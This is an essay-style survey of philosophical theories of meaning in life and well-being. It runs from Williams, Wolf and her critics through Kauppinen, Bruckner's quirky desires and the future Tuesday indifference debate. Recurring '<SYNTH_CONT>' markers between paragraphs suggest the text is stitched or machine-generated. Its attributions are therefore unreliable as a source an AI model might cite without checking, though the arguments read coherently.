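Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire assumes that the person will be alive, as when most people want a good dinner or a roof over their heads. A categorical desire does not depend on that assumption. If a woman wants to finish a novel or see her children grow up, the desire itself gives her a reason to be alive next year. Someone with only conditional desires could have complete and coherent preferences without having any reason to want another year of life.

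Svensson (2017), in *A Subjectivist Account of Life's Meaning*, builds a theory of meaning on this idea. He takes categorical desires to be those that help make up a person's practical identity, roughly her sense of who she is and what she lives for. On his account, her life is meaningful to the extent that these desires are fulfilled. Desires that feel alien to her, as an addict's craving might, are unlikely to count as categorical. Svensson also thinks a theory of meaning should consider the world as well as the person's state of mind, so seeming to write a novel in the experience machine would not be enough for meaning.

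According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheshire Calhoun instead takes the relevant attitude to be a person's judgement that she has good reason to value something highly for its own sake. The reason may apply only to that person.

One of Arpaly's examples is a problem for this proposal. A man is having a passionate affair with another man, although he believes such relationships are wrong and inevitably shallow. Arpaly thinks the affair can still make his life more meaningful. He resembles Kelley's Felicity, whose marriage was good for her although she believed nothing was.

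David Wiggins raised a more general worry about views like Calhoun's. People who look for reasons to live a certain way usually want objective reasons, and often could not go on unless they thought they had them. A subjectivist about meaning can reply that needing to believe in objective reasons does not make them exist. But she must then explain how people who come to accept her theory can keep making the judgements that, on her theory, give life meaning.

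### Becoming more fulfilled

On Parmer's definition, a person is fulfilled by something when they care about it and do what caring about it disposes them to do. He argues that a life can gain meaning even when the person is not fulfilled. In one example, Sophie falls in love with philosophy as an undergraduate, through Nietzsche and Kierkegaard. She later learns that the work requires archival research and much Kant and Hegel, and that she will eventually find many of her own arguments deeply flawed. Gradually she stops caring about philosophy. But it has mattered to her for a long time, and learning more about it has changed her feelings before, so she resolves to persist for a while. Parmer thinks this makes her life more meaningful for her than giving up would.

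Parmer argues that persisting is useful as more than a means to caring again. If a truck killed Sophie before her interest returned, her persistence would still have added meaning. And if only future fulfilment mattered, she should do whatever was most likely to produce it, even if that meant running off to Hollywood, but this advice would ignore her history with philosophy. He concludes that meaning lies in the process of becoming more fulfilled, which can add meaning to a life even if the person never completes it.

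Parmer sets conditions on this process. The person must aim to do some activity well, and doing it well must be at least part of what it is to benefit the thing in question. For example, doing philosophy well is part of what makes the practice of philosophy go better. Doing the activity well must also require her to care more deeply or richly than she has so far, or to do more of the activity. She need not aim at her own fulfilment. These conditions rule out a case in which a scientist secretly alters Sophie's brain every night until she loves philosophy, because her love would not come about in the right way through her own efforts to do philosophy well.

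Taylor's Sisyphus can meet the conditions, at least for a time. For instance, he might find an easier path up the hill and come to care about taking it. The philosopher Susan Wolf objects that his efforts are still futile, but Parmer answers that Sisyphus wants to roll the stone up repeatedly and succeeds in doing so. The activity has no further purpose, but the same is true of many walks people take.

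A person who enjoyed eating excrement would not meet the conditions, because it cannot be done well and benefits nothing. A devotee of flip cup, a simple drinking game, would meet them, but would soon run out of new things to master and care about in the game. There is always more to master and care about in music, so a concert pianist can go on becoming more fulfilled, and her life can be more meaningful for her. The grass counter would presumably gain a little meaning while he improved his technique, but would gain no more after that.

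These verdicts are plausible for pastimes, but they make meaning depend on how long a person can keep developing. A nurse might already care deeply about her patients and do everything for them well. On Parmer's account, her work no longer adds meaning to her life in this way. He accepts a similar result for a pianist with nothing left to learn, and suggests that the pianist might reasonably have a midlife crisis. The result is harder to accept for the nurse, because her patients need her as much as ever. Parmer leaves open whether objectively valuable activities also add meaning, so he could say that her work adds meaning from that source, but then caring would not be the whole explanation.

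### Attraction and aversion

Suppose Ruth and Joan both catalogue old letters in an archive. Ruth loves the letters and can't wait to open the next box. Joan has no interest in them, but she dreads being idle, and cataloguing keeps the dread away. Both would rather catalogue letters than run errands, and rather run errands than sit idle. They would also make the same choices among gambles on these options, so a decision theorist would assign them the same utilities, such as 1 for cataloguing, 0.4 for errands and 0 for idleness.

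Ayars argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* that it matters a great deal whether a person is drawn to what she does or does it only to avoid something else. She describes a professor who teaches only to avoid being fired, marks essays only to avoid her students' anger and does research only because she fears insignificance. Even if the professor avoids all of this, she can still wonder what she will have left. A professor who is drawn to the work itself can answer that question.

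According to Ayars, to be attracted to something is to see it as good, meaning better than neutral, and to be averse to it is to see it as bad, or worse than neutral. She gives no figures, but suppose neutral is 0. Ruth might see cataloguing as worth 10, errands 4 and idleness 0, while Joan sees them as worth 0, −6 and −10. Joan's figures are Ruth's minus 10, so the gaps between the options are the same. Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, both sets of figures represent the same preferences. The two women differ in where they see the neutral point, and expected utility theory does not represent that difference.

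A decision theorist could recover the difference by adding a neutral option, such as an afternoon of dreamless sleep, but only if the theorist already knew that both women see sleep as neutral. Ruth would prefer cataloguing to sleep, and Joan would be indifferent, but the theorist can't learn from these rankings that sleep is neutral for both of them.

Ayars denies that pleasure explains why attraction matters. A melancholy artist may get little pleasure from working towards a great painting, yet her life does not seem empty to her. The frightened professor, by contrast, gets some pleasure from relief whenever she escapes failure. Satisfying the attraction does not fully explain why it matters either, because pursuing an attractive goal can be good for a person before she reaches it, and sometimes if she never does.

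Activists are a difficult case for Ayars. People who fight poverty or cruelty to animals seem to lead meaningful lives, although they are trying to get rid of something bad. She replies that real activists are also drawn to a better world. If the world painlessly ended, there would be no more injustice, but they would not have what they wanted. An activist moved only by hatred of evil would find the work a grim chore. This reply is convincing for most activists. But as Ayars admits, a purely averse activist would be rare if he existed at all, so it is hard to be confident about how his life would feel.

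Her claim is also limited to felt meaning. She leaves open whether a meaningful life must contain something of objective worth, and whether someone without attractions could live a meaningful life in another sense.

### Whether meaning needs objective value

Subjectivists about meaning have several reasons for leaving objective value out. One is that if a person lives meaningfully by being authentic, or true to herself, it makes sense to look at what she cares about. Another is that people often find meaning by becoming absorbed in an activity, and whether they do so depends on them as well as on the activity.

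Critics reply with the example of a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. He may be true to himself and completely absorbed, but his life hardly seems meaningful. Ayars adds the example of a writer who works on a book every night because she fears failure. She is absorbed too, but the work may feel empty to her. Authenticity and absorption better support the claim that meaning requires caring than the claim that caring is enough.

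Another reason for this view is doubt about objective value. Frankfurt complained that attempts to make sense of it "tend to turn out badly". Evers (2017), in *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, also rejects objective values, but he does not think this supports a subjectivist theory of meaning, because what makes a life meaningful is a separate question from what kind of thing a value is. J. J. C. Smart, for example, thought that moral statements express attitudes instead of reporting facts, but he was still a utilitarian. He did not conclude that an action is right whenever it gets the agent what she wants. Similarly, someone could judge that the man with 3,732 hairs leads a meaningless life while accepting that this judgement rests on her own standards.

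Evers uses the same distinction against objectivists. The example of the hairs suggests that some activities give life meaning and others do not, but it does not show that the value of any activity is objective. He also doubts that meaning needs objective value. If people learned that there were no objective values, they would probably not decide that Darwin and Einstein had led meaningless lives. And beauty seems to depend on people's responses, yet lives devoted to art are among the standard examples of meaningful ones. Evers concedes that he has no decisive argument against the objectivist, but his distinction removes one of the main motives for subjectivism about meaning, because people who doubt objective value can still hold that a meaningful life requires more than caring.

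### Who accepts that a trivial life can be meaningful

In 1970, Taylor accepted that a trivial life can have the only kind of meaning worth wanting. Svensson counts only some desires but also accepts that a trivial life can be meaningful, and he considers theories that require worthwhile pursuits elitist. Frankfurt went further and, according to Arpaly, held that even Hitler's life could have been meaningful.

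Others try to avoid or soften the result. Calhoun's theory excludes people who drift into a pastime without judging that they have good reason to value it. Parmer grants Sisyphus's life some meaning, but much less than the pianist's, and Arpaly argues that counting grass would frustrate too many of an ordinary adult's other desires. A few philosophers base meaning on the attitudes of a group instead of an individual. Ayars can stay neutral because she is concerned only with how a life feels.

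Choosing the attitude more carefully helps only up to a point, since someone could have almost any attitude towards counting grass. The grass counter might love counting, identify with it, judge that he has good reason to do it and look forward to the next lawn. Parmer warns that people may misjudge such cases by imagining the life as their own. They would not want to swap places with the man because they care about other things, but this does not show that his life lacks meaning for him. The warning is fair, but it does not explain every such judgement, because someone who cares no more about chess than about grass might still think a chess master's life has more meaning than the grass counter's.

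## The view that meaning needs something worth caring about

A chess master's life may seem more meaningful than the grass counter's, and one explanation is that chess is more worth caring about. Wolf (2010) builds a theory of meaning on this idea in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. She agrees with subjectivists that a person must care about something, but adds that it must be worth caring about. Philosophers call this a hybrid view.

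### Fitting fulfilment

According to Wolf, a person's life has meaning when they love something worthy of love and engage with it in a positive way. Her slogan is that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". She counts being gripped or excited by an activity as love, and engagement includes creating, protecting or honouring the thing. She calls the result fitting fulfilment.

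Wolf's theory combines the popular advice to find your passion with the advice to get involved in something larger than yourself. She takes "larger" to mean that the thing's value must come from outside the person. It doesn't have to be literally larger, since caring for one frail parent can make a life meaningful.

To show that passion is not enough, Wolf returns to Taylor's Sisyphus, whom the gods drug to make him eager to roll stones. He is content, but nothing comes of his work, and she thinks his life still lacks something desirable. She even doubts that the gods did him a favour. She can imagine only two ways he might find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug deludes him into seeing something in the task that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the task is. In both cases he is worse off in one respect than when he hated the stone. Wolf thinks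 delusion is the more plausible explanation, because finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good. Eating a ripe peach can be intensely pleasant, but people would not naturally call it fulfilling.

This diagnosis fits the grass counter less well, because he is intelligent and may have no false beliefs about grass. Wolf would have to say that he merely enjoys counting, or that he is mistaken in thinking it worthwhile.

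Another of Wolf's examples is a man who devotes his life to copying out *War and Peace* by hand. Unlike Sisyphus, he produces something, and she concedes that one more copy of a great novel may have some value. But libraries and bookshops already have plenty of copies, and he could be doing many other things. She concludes that a project's value must be in some proportion to the time and energy a person gives it. Similarly, a goldfish's comfort may matter a little, but not enough to justify a life that revolves around it.

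Caring is necessary too. Wolf mentions housewives, conscripted soldiers and assembly-line workers who know their work is valuable but are bored by it or cannot take pride in it. They may reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. She also imagines that Sisyphus's stone, without his knowing, scares away vultures that would otherwise spread terror and disease in a nearby community. He does much good but doesn't care about it, and she sees no reason to call his life more meaningful because of it.

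Finally, a person must act on her love. Wolf gives no detailed case, but suppose a woman loves an ancient wood that developers plan to clear. She is right to love it, and the news saddens her, but she never visits the wood or tries to save it. On Wolf's theory, her love does not make her life meaningful until she acts on it.

These elements also have to be present in the same activity. The grass counter loves counting, and he solves difficult mathematical problems for a living, which may well be worthwhile. But he takes no pleasure in the mathematics, and the counting is not worth his devotion.

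Wolf thinks fitting fulfilment meets a common human need. People tend to look at their lives as an outsider would, and they want to see something that others could appreciate. An artist whose work everyone scorns may keep going because she believes the work is good and that people may understand it one day. If she is wrong, she has not got what she wanted, even if she feels satisfied.

### Reasons of love

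Philosophers often divide reasons for acting into self-interest and morality. Wolf argues that this leaves out many of the most important reasons people have. When she spends a depressing hour at her brother's hospital bedside, or stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume, she acts out of love, not because she thinks it is best for her or required by duty. People can have the same kind of reason to pursue an activity. A cellist may practise for longer than is good for her because she cares about the music, and Wolf agonises over a philosophy article because she wants the argument to be sound.

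Wolf calls these reasons of love, and she does not think they are always good reasons. Someone who loves her plants may overwater them. Love can also be misplaced, as when a teenager signs over his trust fund to a cult. Wolf defends acting on love only when its object is worthy.

She also resists describing such choices as mere preferences. She wants to visit a friend in hospital because he could use the company, and that would still be a reason to go if she didn't feel like it.

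Arpaly objects that Wolf sometimes writes as if people did these things for the sake of meaning. Someone who acts out of love for art acts for the sake of art. A man who helps his wife because loving her makes his life meaningful has had "one thought too many", as Bernard Williams put it in a similar case. Wolf accepts the correction. If she learned that visiting her friend would add nothing to the meaning of her life, she would still have as much reason to go. On her view, people gain meaning by acting on reasons of love, but they seldom need to think about meaning when they act. She expects the idea of meaning to be more useful to people advising others, raising children or designing schools.

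### How little Wolf claims to know about worth

When Wolf calls a project's value objective, she means two things. The first is that part of the value lies outside the person whose project it is. Eating fine chocolates is good only for the person eating them, but helping someone is also good for the person helped. The second, which is harder to explain, is that a person can be mistaken about whether her project has value. For a time Tolstoy saw no value in his own novels, and a cult member may see great value in obeying her leader.

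Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account of what makes such people wrong, which she calls an unsolved problem in philosophy. She finds it implausible that value is wholly independent of the needs and capacities of conscious beings. She also does not think a community's approval can create value, because if one person can be wrong, so can five thousand. She sees more promise in the proposal that a thing is valuable if a sufficiently rational, sensitive and knowledgeable judge would value it. But it is unclear why an imaginary judge's approval would make something valuable when real people's approval does not. If the judge merely detects value, we still need an account of what the judge is detecting. Enoch raised much the same difficulty for subjectivists about well-being who idealise desires.

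Wolf expects almost anything that many people have valued for a long time to be valuable, although she is unsure about lawn-mower racing and speed-eating contests. When critics ask who is to say which projects are worthwhile, she answers that no one in particular is. She thinks anyone can ask the question, and that people will answer it better if they pool their experience.

### Whether psychology already rules out trivial lives

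Wolf's book includes comments by four critics. Two of them, Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, agree with her about the trivial cases but think she can explain them without appealing to objective worth.

Arpaly denies that any normal adult finds complete fulfilment in keeping a goldfish. People who say they do may have false beliefs, for example that the fish knows when they are talking about it. Even without such beliefs, they would be missing things that people need, such as intimacy and the satisfaction of learning. She contrasts them with a child with an intellectual disability who lives in an institution and learns, with great effort, to look after a goldfish. The work stretches his abilities and gives him a reason for pride, and other people come to see the fish and talk to him. Arpaly thinks it makes sense to say that the goldfish gives his life meaning. Keeping a goldfish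 has no more objective worth in his case than in the adult's, but it benefits him far more.

Haidt draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's interviews with more than a hundred eminent people about their work. Many had begun with a deep interest in an absorbing activity and, over the years, had built up knowledge, friendships and an identity around it. Csikszentmihalyi and his students call this vital engagement. Haidt found an example in a student who had loved horses since childhood, studied their history, chosen her university for its riding team and made most of her close friends through riding. He doubts that people develop vital engagement with sitting on flagpoles.

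Wolf replies that this is no longer a theory about feelings. If people need love, someone who wrongly believes that others love her has an unmet need, however fulfilled she feels. Wolf regards the theory as a serious alternative to her own, but she asks what is so good about doing what comes naturally to human beings. A person may benefit from meeting her natural needs without gaining anything to be proud of. And if someone could go beyond her nature and do something wonderful, that should also be able to make her life meaningful.

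The argument from psychology also depends on what people are usually like, and the grass counter is stipulated to be an exception. Arpaly could reply that to believe in such a man, we would have to revise much of what we think about human beings. That is a good reason to doubt that he exists, but if he did, his life would not lack meaning merely because it would leave other people unfulfilled. Anyone who thinks it would still be meaningless needs a further reason, such as Wolf's.

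Haidt also worries about elitism. Wolf's examples of worthwhile activities include political causes, art and preserving natural beauty, which Haidt says reflect the values of liberal, middle-class Americans. He fears that a theory of objective worth would let someone call his student's riding meaningless, since it does nothing for anybody else. Wolf replies that nobody has the authority to say this, and that the student may be able to explain the value of riding to sceptics. She thinks riders could benefit from asking whether their activity is worthwhile, as philosophers do. If a rider decides that it isn't, she can carry on for fun and find meaning elsewhere.

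Wolf then uses Haidt's example to suggest how worth can arise. Throwing a ball through a hoop is not especially valuable in itself. But people who become interested in basketball develop skills, form friendships and teach others to play, and these things are valuable. Similarly, she supposes that the rules of the sonnet had no value until poets began to work with them.

This is a good answer to the charge of elitism, but it weakens the contrast with trivial lives. If thousands of people trained together to count grass and made friends through it, counting would presumably gain worth in the same way as basketball. Part of the problem with the grass counter's life would then be that he counts alone. Wolf can accept this, but she still has to explain why skill and friendship are valuable.

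### Failure and delusion

The other two critics broadly accept Wolf's approach. The philosopher Robert Adams questions whether a person has to feel fulfilled. His example is Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to assassinate Hitler and overthrow the Nazi government on 20 July 1944. The plot failed and led to hundreds of deaths, including Stauffenberg's own. Someone who spoke to him that evening thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams believes that Stauffenberg's life was extremely meaningful, and that it would have been even if he had despaired of it at the end. (He also thinks the case supports Wolf on reasons of love, since Stauffenberg seems to have acted mainly out of love for Germany and not out of impartial concern for humanity.)

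Adams suggests that love may be all the theory needs on the subjective side, provided the person acts on it coherently. He means that her main purposes should fit together, last for a significant time and show in what she does. Decision theorists require less, since someone could have perfectly consistent preferences without pursuing any purpose for long.

Wolf agrees about Stauffenberg. She points out that he at least showed the world that not all Germans were Nazis or cowards, and that he could have been proud of his courage even if nobody had ever heard of the plot. But she still thinks success matters. A scientist whose research comes to nothing has something to regret, even though she may have trained students and helped a wider enterprise. Wolf also admits that "fulfilment" was a misleading word, because it suggests pleasure or success, but she does not think "love" can replace it.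 A housewife may love her family, and a conscripted soldier his country, yet both may find their lives empty. Wolf settles for a range of positive attitudes, including love and fulfilment, without defining what they have in common.

John Koethe, a poet and philosopher, writes about artists who cannot tell whether they have succeeded. When Picasso held a banquet for the painter Henri Rousseau in 1908, many critics considered Rousseau's work fraudulent, and the banquet may have been a joke at his expense. Rousseau described himself and Picasso as the two great painters of the era. He must have sounded deluded, but he is now an established figure in modern art. The writer Raymond Roussel was just as confident. He closed his curtains when he wrote because he feared that the light from his pen might endanger the world outside. A few distinguished writers and artists admired him, but he remains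 largely unknown.

Koethe argues that an ambitious artist cannot rule out that she is deluded about her own work. She could feel just as committed if it were bad, and if people accept it too readily, that could be a sign that it has failed. Koethe does not deny that some art is objectively better than other art, or that other people can judge it correctly. But he thinks artists have to live with the possibility of delusion, and Wolf agrees.

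On a hybrid view, a person can lead a meaningful life without ever being in a position to know it. On Frankfurt's view, she would only need to find out what she loves to know that her life is meaningful. But artists do worry about whether their work is any good, and they would have less to worry about if loving it were enough to make their lives meaningful. So it may not be an advantage of Frankfurt's view that it makes meaning easier to recognize.

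### Views on which caring is optional

Suppose Mother Teresa found her work with the poor boring and felt alienated from it. Wolf would doubt that it gave her life much meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks the work could still have given her life some meaning, and would have given it more if she had taken pride in it or identified with it. He holds that caring adds to meaning but is not required, and that people gain meaning by using their rational nature in exceptional ways.

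Some consequentialists go further and hold that the meaning of a life depends only on the good it does. Aaron Smuts argues that a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good, which for him includes achievement and aesthetic value as well as moral worth. Stevenson, in *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, narrows this to the well-being of others. On his theory, a life gains meaning by making others better off and loses it by making them worse off, and its overall meaning is the balance of the two. If reading every book in a library were an achievement, Smuts could say that it gave the reader's life meaning, but Stevenson could say so only if it also helped somebody else.

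Stevenson excludes a person's own well-being because counting it seems to give the wrong result in two cases that Metz devised. In the first, you and a friend meet a hungry bear, which will catch at least one of you, and you can expect slightly more well-being than your friend. If your own well-being counted, throwing your friend to the bear would add the most meaning to your life. In the second, a mother gives food to her young son, although it would do her somewhat more good than him. If her own well-being counted, eating the food herself would have added more meaning to her life.

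Stevenson thinks that people who say a meaningful life requires caring confuse finding a life meaningful with its being meaningful. He thinks subjectivists about meaning have described fulfilment, which is another way a life can be good. His theory therefore implies that Sisyphus's life is meaningful if his stone keeps the vultures away, whether or not he knows about them. Stevenson considers the grass counter's life meaningless because it does nothing for anyone else. But Rawls's grass counter solves mathematical problems for paying clients. If his solutions help enough people, Stevenson's theory implies that his life is meaningful because of that work rather than the counting.

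The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Wolf observes that when people say their own lives lack meaning, they are usually complaining about how those lives feel, but when they call someone else's life meaningful, they are usually thinking of what that person has done. Stevenson's theory suits judgements about other people, but it would be little comfort to the bored Mother Teresa, who could know exactly how much good she was doing and still feel that something was missing.

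Metz also has other objections to consequentialism. Suppose one person gives inherited money to a poor community, and another works hard to bring about the same benefits. The worker's life seems to gain more meaning, although the results are the same. Wells (2015), in *Meaning in Consequences*, replies that a consequentialist can treat the hard work as part of what makes the results good, drawing on G. E. Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In the same way, a consequentialist can say that the world is better when people appreciate the good they do, and so agree with Metz that Mother Teresa's life would have more meaning if she were not alienated from her work.

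Wells acknowledges that a consequentialist can give this reply to any example by adjusting what counts as a good result, so examples alone cannot settle the debate. He suggests comparing how well the theories explain their verdicts. Consequentialism seems to do worse on that test, at least about hard work. The worker's effort seems to matter because it is her own contribution to the community. A consequentialist can reach the same verdict by calling the outcome better because she worked for it, but that does not explain why her effort matters.

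### The shape of a life

So far, these theories have concerned what a person cares about and what she does. Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time*, argues that it also matters how the periods of her life are related. He compares four people:

- James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after two drug dealers shoot each other. He spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife.
- Maria comes from a similar background and cares for her large family. She studies at night and eventually becomes a leading scientist.
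- Harry lives off his family's wealth until his father is caught running a pyramid scheme. He ends up as a night janitor, drinking and cursing his luck.
- Joan, who also grew up rich, founds a clinic for the poor in Africa. Soldiers destroy it and kill the staff and patients. She ends up in a repetitive, low-paid job, dejected by her failure.

Kauppinen stipulates that all four people's moment-to-moment well-being adds up to the same total. James's and Maria's lives get better over time, and Harry's and Joan's get worse. He ranks Maria's life as the best to have lived, followed by Joan's, James's and Harry's. If the order of good and bad times were what mattered, James's life should rank above Joan's. Kauppinen concludes that this order matters less than how people's good and bad times are connected with their efforts and goals.

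The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of a life's shape. Kauppinen asks readers to ignore benefits to other people, which is hard because both of the lives he ranks highest belong to people who help others. Stevenson could explain why those lives seem more meaningful without mentioning their shape.

On Kauppinen's account, a life is meaningful when it is appropriate for the person to feel fulfilled by it and for others to admire it. This depends on whether her goals are valuable, how far they stretch her abilities, how easily someone else could replace her and whether she succeeds. Over a whole life, it also depends on whether her earlier activities lead her to better goals later or make her more skilful or successful in pursuing them.

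Kauppinen's main example is Martin Luther King, who led the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. If King had gone on to lead similar successful boycotts in Birmingham, Memphis and other cities, his life would certainly have been meaningful, but Kauppinen thinks it would have been less admirable than the life he actually led. A life of unrelated projects has a different weakness, because the person gains nothing from her past. Someone who devotes her whole life to one goal stakes everything on reaching it, and even her choice of partner has to serve it.

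Kauppinen calls a life coherent when its periods build on one another. This kind of coherence has little to do with coherent preferences. The grass counter could keep the same consistent ranking for fifty years while each afternoon repeated the last. A woman might change her preferences completely after a failed project and still lead a coherent life in Kauppinen's sense, if the failure taught her to choose a better project.

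Some philosophers deny that a meaningful life has to resemble a story. Galen Strawson, for example, sees his life as a series of disconnected episodes. Kauppinen replies that Strawson's earlier activities may still inform his later ones, whether or not he tells a story about them. But a life is not meaningful just because its parts build on one another. If a man spent decades getting better at counting grass, Kauppinen would still ask whether counting grass was a valuable goal.

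### The cost of objective worth

All these philosophers need some account of what makes a goal or result valuable regardless of what the person pursuing it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists about ten proposals, including creativity, virtue and the use of reason, and reports that philosophers have not converged on any of them. Some writers doubt that such value exists. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson argue that people believe in an objective morality because the belief helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, not because it is true. A similar argument might apply to beliefs about which lives are worthwhile. Wolf accepts that if the objective value her theory requires does not exist, nobody's life is meaningful in her sense.

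Stevenson may need to assume less than the others. He has to hold that it matters how well other people's lives go, but he could leave open what makes them go well. If their lives go well when they get what they prefer, someone who devoted her life to providing lawns for contented grass counters could lead a very meaningful life, even if none of the counters did. Wolf cannot limit her assumptions in this way, because she thinks art and knowledge can be worthwhile even when they make nobody's life noticeably better.

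Kauppinen sets these doubts aside because most current theories of value allow us to call some things objectively valuable, including theories on which value judgements express attitudes. Evers, too, allows someone to judge a life meaningless by her own standards. This is the easiest way to keep the verdict on the grass counter, but it means giving up the claim that his mistake is independent of everyone's attitudes. The grass counter could accept that his life is meaningless by her standards and still see no reason to stop counting.

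## Whether people with coherent but strange or cruel aims live badly

The grass counter is the best known of several imaginary people whom philosophers use to test the claim that satisfying coherent and informed preferences is enough for a good life. The argument runs the same way for each of them:

1. There could be a person with a certain strange or cruel aim.
2. His preferences are coherent, informed and satisfied.
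3. His life is not good.
4. So satisfying coherent and informed preferences is not enough for a good life.

If coherent preferences are enough for a good life, they are enough in every possible case. One possible person who has them and lives badly therefore refutes the claim, even if nobody like that has ever lived. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the claim has to deny at least one premise.

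David Brink describes a man devoted to collecting lint, and Richard Kraut describes a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Both critics think it obvious that these activities do the men no good. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that satisfying such desires, which he calls quirky, can be good for a person. He considers two other defences of this view before giving his own.

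Richard Brandt counts only informed desires. If the grass counter would lose interest in lawns once he vividly understood what else he could do, then his preferences are not fully informed and premise 2 is false. Bruckner doubts that he would lose interest. The people in these examples value something that others consider worthless. They are not short of facts or bad at reasoning, and more information would probably not change what they value.

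Mark Lukas denies premise 3 instead. He wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and he accepts that satisfying this desire would benefit him, but only negligibly, because it is one of a vast number of desires he has. Bruckner replies that this may be true of an idle wish, but not of a desire that someone's whole life revolves around, as with the person devoted to grass.

### The saucer of mud

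The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discusses a man who wants a saucer of mud. Other people will struggle to make sense of his desire until he tells them what good he sees in having one. Anscombe calls this sort of answer a desirability characterisation, and Bruckner uses it to determine which desires count towards well-being. On Bruckner's account, satisfying a desire is good for a person if and only if she could, when asked, explain what she sees in its object in a way that others would understand, even if they don't find the object attractive themselves.

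Bruckner also applies the condition to ordinary desires. If a woman wants to watch the sunset because the colours are gorgeous, watching it is good for her. If she can only say that she was brought up to watch sunsets and does it from habit, she has explained where the desire came from but not what she sees in sunsets, and Bruckner concludes that watching one is not good for her. People rarely ask for such explanations because they can easily supply them for one another. The man with the saucer has more to explain, but he might say that he enjoys the contours of the mud as other people enjoy a landscape carved by glaciers.

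The grass counter can pass the test too. He might say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that it has taught him to appreciate the differences between blades. But he can't pass by saying only "I just like it." Bruckner accepts that answer from someone choosing chocolate ice cream over vanilla, because everyone knows what sort of pleasure she means, but not from someone who counts grass or collects goat hooves, where it reports only a brute attraction.

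Two grass counters might have the same preferences and enjoy their afternoons equally, though only one is good with words. Bruckner would let the less articulate man confirm a description someone else offered. But if no description seemed right to him, Bruckner's condition would imply that counting did him no good, even though he enjoyed it. This is hard to accept. A person's ability to explain a desire seems to be evidence that he gets something out of satisfying it, not what makes satisfying it good for him.

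One of the journal's referees also objected that people can understand why someone counts grass and still think he is wasting his time. Bruckner answers that a man who shows what he sees in an activity has shown that it has a point, and that critics who assume from the start that counting is worthless leave a desire theorist no possible reply. That is fair, but his sample explanations mention pleasure, beauty and challenge, which hedonists or objective list theorists already regard as good. Bruckner replies that pleasure can be part of an activity that a person wants for its own sake. Someone who wants a hammer to build a house wants it as a means, but someone who wants a pleasant walk in the park does not want the walk as a means to pleasure. The grass counter may likewise want the counting itself, but this leaves open whether the counting is good for him because he wants it or because he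 enjoys it.

Bruckner's defence of a desire theory also concedes that coherent and informed preferences are not enough. A man could have coherent, informed and satisfied preferences but be unable to explain the most important one. Bruckner holds that satisfying that preference would not be good for him, and counts this verdict as an advantage over theories that rely on full information.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

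The philosopher Sharon Street calls people like the grass counter ideally coherent eccentrics, and defended them in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Her subject is reasons for action, not well-being, and Bruckner warns that it is treacherous to draw conclusions about one from the other. But her method applies to both. She argues that our reactions to an eccentric are philosophically irrelevant unless we imagine him accurately and in full depth. According to Bruckner's summary, when we try, we find either that his desires do give him reasons or that we cannot conceive of such a person. Someone who fitted the description might also be so unlike a human being that reactions we formed among humans would be a poor guide to him.

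The paper's title refers to a 1984 example by Derek Parfit. A man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, because he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will regret his choice, but he doesn't care about the regret either. Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

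The axioms of decision theory do not forbid this. Suppose the Tuesday operation would cause 8 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 3. The man could prefer whichever option has the lower expected total of pain, leaving out any pain on future Tuesdays, so that the Tuesday operation counts as 0 and the Wednesday operation as 3. His preferences would be complete and transitive and would satisfy the other axioms. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, suggests that rationality also includes some pressure to treat like cases alike, so a man who avoids pain on other days should avoid it on Tuesdays. A subjectivist could accept this as an extra requirement of coherence. But the man could meet it by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which Chappell thinks might just make him "more consistently irrational".

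Whether he is a counterexample depends on what Tuesday is like for him. Chappell's earlier piece, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), reports that Street distinguishes two possibilities. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he has every motive to make sure he can't cancel the operation, but by Tuesday morning he wants to cancel it. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. In that case some of his preferences are frustrated, so premise 2 is false.

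The other possibility is that he remains indifferent all through Tuesday. Street imagines a man called Indy, whose species has perhaps evolved a weekly cycle of detachment. Indy feels pain on Tuesdays, but it does not trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If his Tuesdays are like this, the operation is no longer obviously bad for him, and premise 3 becomes doubtful.

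Chappell objects that Indy does not care which day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. His preferences could be responding to a difference in how pain feels. Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, in which the man has the same psychology every day and discounts certain pains purely because they fall on a Tuesday. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising as ever.

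Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. One will brainwash him into thinking that Tuesday is Wednesday, then make him suffer intensely that day. The other will make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the Tuesday session, and then he no longer seems reasonable. Choosing the Wednesday session would sensibly minimize his suffering, but it would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

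The man who chooses Tuesday is a much better counterexample than Indy, because he suffers. A preference theorist might point out that while he is in the machine, he wants the pain to stop, so one of his preferences is frustrated. But he minds the pain only because he believes that it is Wednesday, and a theory of informed preferences discounts preferences that rest on false beliefs. On that theory, intense suffering would apparently not be bad for him at all. Anyone who cannot believe this has a good reason to reject the theory. They could still avoid objectivism about well-being by counting how much he minds the pain at the time.

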